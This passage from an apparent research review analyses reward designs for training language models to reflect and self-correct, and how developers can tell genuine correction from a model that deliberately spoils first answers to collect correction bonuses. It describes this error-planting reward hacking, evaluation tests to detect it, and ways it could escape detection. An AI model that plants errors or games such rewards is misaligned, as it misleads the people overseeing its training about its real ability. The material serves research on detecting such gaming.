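| accuracy and consistency | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The best result came from using all three rewards, and the paper concludes that they complement one another. But adding the reflection reward lowered accuracy in two of the four comparisons, by 3.4 and 2.3 points. If accuracy varies that much between runs for reasons other than the reward, the gain of 4.2 points could be partly chance.

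The penalty can also apply to useful reflection. It depends only on the verdict, so a reflection that correctly changes the defect's reported location from one corner of the image to another counts as unhelpful and loses 0.5. The accuracy reward for location is at most 0.5, which only cancels the penalty.

### When revising is worth the charge

An honest model should revise if the expected gain exceeds the charge. Let $q$ be the probability that its current answer is wrong, $\rho$ the repair rate, $\delta$ the break rate and $c$ the charge for revising, and let a right final answer be worth 1. The expected change in reward is the earlier formula for reflection gain, minus the charge:

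$$q\rho - (1-q)\delta - c$$

which is positive when

$$q > \frac{\delta + c}{\rho + \delta}$$

With no charge, this threshold is the earlier break-even point for first-answer accuracy, applied to a single answer. At a repair rate of 60% and a break rate of 10%, the model should revise if its answer has more than a 14% chance of being wrong. A charge of 0.25 raises the threshold to 50%.

Once the charge reaches the repair rate, the threshold is 100%, so revising doesn't raise the expected reward even when the first answer is certain to be wrong. Training then favors repeating the first answer, which is behavior collapse. The lower the model's repair rate, the smaller the charge that causes this. The table gives the threshold for several sets of rates.

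| Rates | Repair rate | Break rate | No charge | Charge of 0.1 | Charge of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 60% | 10% | 14% | 29% | 50% |
| MATH, before training | 9.7% | 30.0% | 76% | never | never |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% | 14% | 73% | never |
| Image model, before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 6.5% | 24% | 61% | never |
| Image model, after reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 8.8% | 12% | 26% | 46% |

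The image model in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws a picture from a written request, inspects the result and can edit it up to three times. Its rates compare the first picture with the last, so its thresholds apply to the decision whether to start editing.

A charge of 0.25 would be reasonable for the trained image model, but it would have stopped the untrained one from editing. A model that never revises gets no practice at repairs, so its repair rate is unlikely to rise above the charge. A developer who tunes the charge on a finished model and then applies it from the start of training could cause the collapse that correction bonuses were meant to prevent. Starting with no charge and raising it as the repair rate improves would be safer.

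An extra penalty for breaks is less likely to cause total collapse. If each break costs an extra $b$, the formula becomes

$$q > \frac{(1+b)\,\delta + c}{\rho + (1+b)\,\delta}$$

With $c = 0$ and a repair rate above zero, the threshold stays below 100% however large the penalty, because revising an answer that is certain to be wrong can't break a correct one. With the example rates and $b = 1$, it rises only from 14% to 25%.

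This protection depends on whether the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. If it can't, $q$ is its overall error rate. A model that is right 90% of the time would then estimate a 10% chance of error on every question and should never revise at the example rates, even without a charge.

The same reasoning helps explain a comparison in *M3-AD* of four versions of its reflection reward, all of which gave 1 for a fix. The thresholds below assume the example rates and an equally weighted accuracy reward.

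| Reward for unhelpful reflection | Reward for a break | Reflecting pays when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 0% (always) |
| +0.5 | −1 | 0% (always) |
| 0 | −1 | 14% |
| −0.5 | −1 | 39% |

The paper reports that the first three versions tended to produce redundant or ineffective reflection, and that the last gave the most robust results. The first two clearly should produce such reflection, since they reward it. The third neither rewards nor penalizes an empty check, so it does nothing to remove the model's existing habit of checking. The model learned that habit in the imitation stage, where 30% of the easy examples contained a reflection.

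The last version removes the habit but also discourages some useful reflection. A model whose answer has a 30% chance of being wrong would be right more often if it reflected, but this reward gives it no incentive to do so.

### An image model that stopped too soon

The model trained by Fan and colleagues writes a short reflection after each picture, then either edits the picture or declares it done. An automatic checker scores each picture during training. In the main version of the reward, declaring a wrong picture done brings a penalty of 0.5, and declaring a right one done earns nothing beyond the picture's own score.

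If $p$ is the model's confidence that its picture is right, stopping changes its expected reward by $-0.5(1-p)$. This is zero only at $p = 1$, so the break-even confidence for stopping is 100%. The model therefore learned never to stop early and used all three edits on every request, even when the first picture was already right.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a bonus for stopping on a right picture and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one. They calculate that the break-even confidence fell from 100% to 50%. A bonus of 0.5 would produce that figure, because stopping then changes the reward by $0.5p - 0.5(1-p)$, which is zero when the picture is equally likely to be right or wrong. With the penalty for editing a right picture included, stopping would earn more reward than editing at any confidence above a third.

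The model now stopped too early. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colors, numbers and positions, 112 of its 116 failures were wrong pictures it had accepted. After 500 training updates, its final accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the version that kept editing, which had the same number of updates.

The count of 112 overstates the harm. The version that kept editing also failed on about 100 of the 553 requests, because it couldn't repair every picture and ruined some good ones. The two versions differ by three points, based on one run each. But the results clearly show that the rewards for stopping controlled how often the model stopped.

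After 500 updates, the model repaired 61.1% of wrong first pictures and broke 9.3% of right ones. At those rates, editing raises accuracy when the chance of error is above 13%, so the model should stop editing when it is about 87% confident that the picture is right. One reward's break-even point is 100% confidence and the other's is 50% or lower, so neither suits this model.

Editing every picture also spoils some that were already correct. In one example, the model drew four giraffes as requested, miscounted them as three, and added a fifth. After 1,000 updates, final accuracy reached 84%, but the model still spoiled 8.8% of the pictures it had got right at first. If it had left just those pictures unedited, accuracy would have been about six points higher.

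The model may have some of the information it would need for this. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations scored a passing picture higher than a failing one about 81% of the time.

The reward also penalizes revisions that make a picture worse. It adds 0.3 times each improvement in the picture's score and subtracts 0.5 times each drop. On their own, these terms would make lowering the score and then restoring it a net loss. But the reward adds another 0.3 for improvements beyond the largest one, to encourage repairs over several rounds.

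Suppose the first picture scores 0 and the model fixes it completely with one edit, for a total of 1.3. If it then ruins the picture and fixes it again, the total is 1.4, because the damage subtracts 0.5 and the second repair adds 0.6. The gain is too small to justify much risk, since ruining the picture raises the expected total only if the second repair succeeds more than about 94% of the time. The model has no such incentive to make the first picture worse, because all the attempts in a group start from the same one and training doesn't reinforce it.

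### Charging for the length of a reflection

A penalty can also depend on how much the model writes. *ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) trains an agent that answers questions with tools such as web search and image analysis. If a tool call fails, the agent writes a reflection that names the type of error, quotes the evidence and plans a fix, and then tries again. The reward for success is 1, minus 0.1 times a penalty proportional to the length of the reflection. Success on the first try has no penalty, so a failed call followed by a repair always gets a lower reward than a call that works at once.

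This is a simple defense against manufactured errors, but an optional bonus that Zhang and Shou also tested undoes it. The bonus is worth up to 0.3, and half of it depends on a reflection that correctly quotes the failure. A perfect first call has no reflection, so it can earn at most 1.15. A failed call with a well-grounded reflection and a successful repair can earn 1.3 minus the length penalty. Failing first therefore earns more if the penalty for the reflection is less than 0.15. The quoted evidence has to match a failure stored in the training data, which limits the errors a policy could plant for a higher reward. The paper reports no sign that the policy planted any.

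The default version, without this bonus, answered 67.7% of questions correctly on GTA, a set of 229 tool-use tasks, and 23.4% on GAIA, a harder benchmark built around documents. SPORT, an earlier method using the same base model and tools, scored 60.3% and 20.6%. A version with free-form reflections scored 65.3% and 21.4%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty or show that it shortened reflections. The penalty probably has little influence on when the agent reflects, because fixed rules determine that. In use, the agent reflects after a tool error, an empty result or a call made with unusually low confidence, and at most once per step. The penalty can still make reflections shorter, and it gives the agent an incentive to get the call right the first time.

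### Charging for reflection words

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, charge for words instead. Their method, ARLCP, counts "wait", "check", "but", "however", "hmm" and similar words in a reasoning trace. *REA-RL*, which penalized solutions for containing too few such words, used some of the same ones. A right answer earns

$$1 - \alpha_1 f(\text{reflection words}) - \alpha_2 f(\text{length})$$

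and a wrong answer earns nothing. The function $f$ runs from 0 to 1 and compares a trace with the right answers in its batch. The two weights always add up to 0.2. The weight on reflection words, $\alpha_1$, is 0.05 for traces with up to 40 of them, 0.1 for 41 to 80 and 0.15 above that.

The formula's weight on reflection rises with the number of reflection words in the trace. Yu and colleagues describe this as adapting to the difficulty of the problem, with more room for reflection on hard ones, but the formula infers difficulty from that same count. A model that pads its trace on an easy problem with reflection words therefore makes the problem look hard.

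The reward does penalize reflection less on hard problems, for another reason. It deducts the penalty only when the answer is right. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, even the full penalty of 0.2 lowers its average reward by only 0.02, and extra reflection increases the average reward if it raises the success rate above 12.5%. At a success rate of 60%, reflection that brought the full penalty would have to raise the rate above 75%.

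The table shows changes from the starting models, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and training | Accuracy, in points | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, ARLCP | +2.7 | −35.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, ARLCP | +5.8 | −53.1% |
| 1.5 billion, fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.1 | +5.5 | −47.5% |
| 1.5 billion, reflection charge only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| 1.5 billion, length charge only | +1.4 | −58.1% |

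Adjusting the penalty weights added only 0.3 points of accuracy over fixed ones. Penalizing reflection words mattered more. The run that penalized only length shortened the traces most but gained much less accuracy, which suggests that ARLCP removed text the model needed less.

That doesn't show that the method keeps useful checks, since counting words doesn't distinguish them from empty ones. In one example, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved a problem in 9,713 tokens with 115 reflection words. The trained model reached the same answer in 1,479 tokens with 8 reflection words, and it still stopped to double-check its steps.

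The higher accuracy has other possible causes. Yu and colleagues cut off every trace at about 16,000 tokens, and the small model's traces on the hardest problems averaged over 12,000, so some probably ended before reaching an answer. Shorter traces would finish more often even if the model reasoned no better. This can't account for the whole gain, because accuracy also rose from 78.5% to 87.3% on GSM8K, where traces averaged only about 1,000 tokens. But none of the comparison runs used reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone, so that kind of training could explain part of the rise on GSM8K.

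Yu and colleagues also observe that wrong answers contain more reflection words than right ones, and argue that too much reflection keeps models stuck in bad lines of reasoning. Hard problems would produce the same pattern, because they cause both more errors and more reflection.

Too strong a penalty reduced the gain in accuracy. In shorter training runs, raising the total weight from 0.2 to 0.3 shortened the traces by 30.7% instead of 21.7%, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points instead of 3.6. At the higher weight, the penalty had probably begun to remove reasoning the model needed.

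The training algorithm can have the same effect as a stronger penalty. With GRPO, ARLCP shortened traces by 65.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Yu and colleagues therefore used RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs but doesn't divide the difference by the rewards' standard deviation.

Suppose four right answers earn 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 after the penalty. RLOO gives the best an advantage of +0.04, while GRPO gives it about +1.3, magnifying a small penalty as it does a small bonus. Under GRPO, even a mild penalty for reflection therefore strongly pushes the model to stop reflecting on questions it always gets right.

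## How to tell real correction from staged correction

After choosing a reward, a developer still has to check whether the model is gaming it. Reflection gain isn't enough to tell, because it rises both when revisions improve and when first answers get worse. The table shows a hypothetical model before training and three ways training might change it. In the last row, the model spoils half of the answers it would have got right, then corrects 95% of the ones it spoiled.

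| | First answers right | Repair rate | Final answers right | Reflection gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 65% | 5 points |
| Better at repairs | 60% | 40% | 73% | 13 points |
| Weaker first answers | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Planted errors | 30% | 52% | 65% | 35 points |

The break rate is 5% throughout. The model that plants errors has the largest reflection gain and the best repair rate, but its final answers are no better than before training. Lin and colleagues warn that choosing between models by reflection gain favors those with weaker first answers.

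An evaluator therefore needs first-answer accuracy and final accuracy as well as the two rates. The best comparison is with a model trained for just as long without a reward for correction. Training usually improves first answers, so a model can plant errors in them and still have higher first-answer accuracy than it had before training.

### A model that argues with itself

Abbasloo and Cheng had seen models degrade their first answers in their own codebase, and they checked for this exploit in their method of training a model to argue against itself. The model answers a question, then acts as its own challenger in a separate conversation. It then returns to its original role, judges whether the challenger's answer is right, and gives a final answer. Training reinforces the first answer, the judgment and the final answer together, but not the challenge.

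Besides the rewards for right answers, the model earns 0.4 for a correct ruling. It loses 0.5 if it gives up a right answer, or if it stays wrong when the challenger was right. A penalty only for giving up right answers would have favored a model that never changes its answer.

Abbasloo and Cheng compared runs at matching training steps and found no meaningful drop in first-answer accuracy. Over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first answers averaged 55.6%, compared with 54.1% in a run that rewarded only single answers. Gemma-2 9B's averaged 36.9%, compared with 37.0%. Abbasloo and Cheng call this a control rather than a result, because first answers improved in every run.

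A model could also manufacture a gain by answering badly and then copying the challenger. In runs that rewarded the ruling, the final answer matched the challenger's at a rate of 0.393 to 0.419. The rate was 0.693 in a run with the same exchange but a reward only for the first answer, and 0.705 in a run without a ruling. Copying therefore doesn't explain the gain. But a model can repair a planted error without copying, by writing the answer it held back.

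Fewer than 2% of answers were unreadable in the runs that used the paper's own method. An unreadable first answer also set the whole reward to −0.75, so planting one would have lowered the model's reward.

Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a model could pass all these checks while refusing challenges it should accept. They tested for this separately, on 327 questions with seventeen challengers. The trained Qwen model kept a correct answer against an incorrect challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%, but it accepted a correct challenge only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%.

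Abbasloo and Cheng also had three other models grade the reasoning behind some final answers. The graders rated about half of 89 successful corrections by untrained models as involving no genuine reasoning. The graders didn't assess the trained models' corrections. Abbasloo and Cheng caution that grading visible text can't separate good reasoning from good presentation.

The reward may explain some of the clean results, since planting an error and fixing it could at best earn as much as keeping a right answer. In one variant, planting could earn more. Not counting the reward for the ruling, that variant gave up to 2.3 for a fix when the challenger was also wrong, and 1.5 for keeping a right answer. It got only one fewer first answer right on the 327 questions than the main version. But when the trained Qwen model and its challenger were both wrong, the model found the right answer only about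 4% of the time, so training probably had few such fixes to reinforce.

### Separating better decisions from easier situations

Abbasloo and Cheng split each change in final accuracy into two parts. One part comes from a different mix of situations, such as the model starting with a right answer more often. The other, which they call skill, comes from the model ending up right more often in the same kind of situation.

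For the invented model that plants errors, this split gives −22.5 points for situations and +22.5 for skill. The apparent gain in skill arises only because the planted errors are easier to repair than the old ones, and the large loss from situations reveals the planted errors. The trained Qwen model doesn't show this pattern, since it gained 1.3 points from situations and 11.1 from skill.

The warning sign can fail in a model that gives in to almost any challenge. Untrained Gemma kept a correct answer only 25.1% of the time when wrongly challenged, but accepted a correct challenge 93.2% of the time. Giving a wrong first answer on purpose could therefore lead to a correct challenge, which it handled better. First-answer accuracy is the safer measure for such a model, and Gemma's rose from about 40% to 58% on these questions.

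A stronger test gives the trained model first answers that it didn't write. Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of a model the untrained version's first answers and the same challenges from an outside model. With Gemini-3.8-flash as the challenger, the trained Qwen model ended up right 66.4% of the time and the untrained one 52.3%. With Claude-Haiku-4.5, the figures were 55.5% and 49.4%. The trained model couldn't have planted these errors, so its better decisions were real. It might still plant errors in answers it writes itself, so a check of first-answer accuracy is also necessary.

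### Comparing a model's own errors with errors from outside

A model that plants errors should correct its own mistakes much more often than another model's, because it plants errors on questions it can answer. Abbasloo and Cheng don't make this comparison, but we can make a rough one from their figures. When the challenger was right, the trained Qwen model corrected 53.3% of its own wrong answers and 58.3% of the untrained model's. For Gemma, the figures were 55.4% and 63.0%. Planted errors would have raised the first figure in each pair relative to the second. However, the challengers wrote new arguments for each set of answers, so the two sets differ in more than which model made the errors.

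Such comparisons need a baseline from before training, because ordinary models already treat errors in their own replies differently from errors in the user's message. Tsui found that the tested models without reasoning training were much worse at correcting errors in their own replies, while reasoning models had little or no gap. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer on school-level problems 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work doesn't formally explain why writing an error makes it harder for a model to detect, so the normal gap for a new model is hard to predict.

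Tsui inserted the errors to make sure that the model had the knowledge to correct them. The test is therefore good at detecting when a model fails to correct errors it could fix, but it can't show which errors the model makes deliberately. An evaluator looking for deliberate errors has to use the model's own first answers.

### Asking for an answer with no revision to follow

If a model has learned to give worse first answers only when a second attempt is coming, its first answers should be better when it gets only one attempt. Researchers don't seem to have tested this on a model known to have spoiled its first answers.

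The closest experiment is in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on school-level word problems, telling it when an answer was wrong and letting it try again. They compared it with a model trained with only one attempt per problem. The two did about equally well when allowed up to eight turns, but the model trained with several attempts did worse when it had to answer without seeing earlier attempts.

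The reward had no bonus for improvement, so this isn't evidence of planted errors. The weakness also appeared when training reinforced only the last answer and gave failed attempts no credit. It was smaller when a late success earned less than an early one. A model can therefore come to depend on later attempts just because training gives the early ones too little weight, and a poor single answer doesn't show whether this happened or the model learned to plant errors.

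The test also works only if the model can distinguish the two situations. Abbasloo and Cheng ask for the first answer with an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention a challenge. A model that had learned to spoil answers to that prompt would probably spoil them in everyday use too, so their measure of first-answer accuracy already serves as the single-answer test.

If both the single answer and the first answer are bad, the model may have lost the skill or may be answering badly out of habit. A developer could retrain it briefly on a few correct single answers and see whether its accuracy returns faster than a weaker model learns. This is a proposal, and it would need a control model that had really lost the skill.

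### Removing reflection from a trace

Evaluators can recover something like a first answer from a single reasoning trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark each point where a trace reached a possible answer. People checked a sample of these marks and judged 94% of them correct. Across eight reasoning models, the text after the first possible answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged.

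These figures give a rough baseline. If training with a correction reward raised the gain to 20 points while the first possible answers got worse, the developer should suspect planted errors. Kang and colleagues also stopped traces early, once a few plausible answers had appeared, which cut token use by 24.5% and accuracy by at most 2.9%. A model that planted wrong answers and fixed them later would lose far more accuracy if stopped early. But neither measure would catch an error that the model corrects before stating any answer, like the wrong multiplication in the pen problem.

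It is harder to test whether a single check is real. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 apparently empty steps in 314 traces. The model's committed answer never changed during any of these steps, which the paper takes as a sign that they verified nothing. But if most of those answers were already right, real checks could have produced much the same result, because there would have been little to correct.

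Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, deal with this by giving the check something to catch. They make small changes to the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

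$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|\text{change, earlier steps intact}| + |\text{change, earlier steps altered}|\bigr)$$

Suppose that altering a check lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are correct, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The score is the average of the two drops, $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.50)$, or about 0.26. If we had only deleted the check from the original trace, the check would have looked useless.

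On MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps were checks, but most were intermediate calculations, so a low score doesn't by itself identify a fake check. A developer would have to compare the scores of checks before and after training to find out whether a reward for checking had produced empty checks.

A manufactured error passes this test easily. If a model writes "80 × 3 = 210" and then corrects it, altering the correction can change the final answer, so the correction scores well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their score might serve as a training reward, but that could encourage a model to make errors so that its corrections would matter.

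### Looking for errors that are too easy

The most direct test would check whether training has made a model's errors easier to repair. A rising repair rate can't show this, because the model may have become better at repairs. To separate the two explanations, the developer could give the trained model's wrong answers to the original model, whose repair skill hasn't changed, and see how many it corrects. If the original model corrected 20% of its own errors and 50% of the trained model's, the errors would have become easier to repair.

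The developer could also check where the errors fall. Honest errors should be rare on questions that the original model almost always got right. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the original model gets 1,000 of them right 97% of the time. It should make about 30 errors on those 1,000. If training teaches it to spoil one in twenty of its right answers to them, it will make about 78. Overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, which improvement on other questions could easily hide, but errors on the easy questions would more than double.

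Training can also make a model forget things it used to know. A forgotten answer should be hard to repair without help, whereas a model can repair a planted error almost every time.

Both tests are proposals, and no published study seems to have run either on a model suspected of planting errors. Abbasloo and Cheng measured how often the original model answered each training question correctly, using 32 samples per question, but only to decide which questions to train on. They excluded questions it answered correctly more than 60% of the time, which are the ones where planting an error would have been safest.

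### What could still escape

Rare errors would be hard to find by measuring accuracy alone. On 327 questions, a first-answer accuracy of about 71% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If two models were tested on separate sets of questions, a developer would need more than 30,000 questions per model to detect a one-point drop reliably. Testing both on the same questions would require fewer, but probably still more than a few hundred.

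Small flaws are even harder to detect when answers have graded scores. If a chart model lowered its first score by 0.01 on one chart in ten, its average first score would fall by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues' fixed bonus would still reward the model for correcting each flaw. A developer could look for an unusual number of tiny improvements, but honest polishing produces those too. A flaw in something the grader doesn't measure wouldn't appear in the scores, but correcting it wouldn't earn a bonus either.

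A model could also plant errors only on questions of medium difficulty. If it normally gets a question right half the time, a wrong answer followed by a correction is not suspicious. To detect this, the developer would have to sample the same question many times and check whether the model now fails first and then succeeds more often than its original accuracy would predict.
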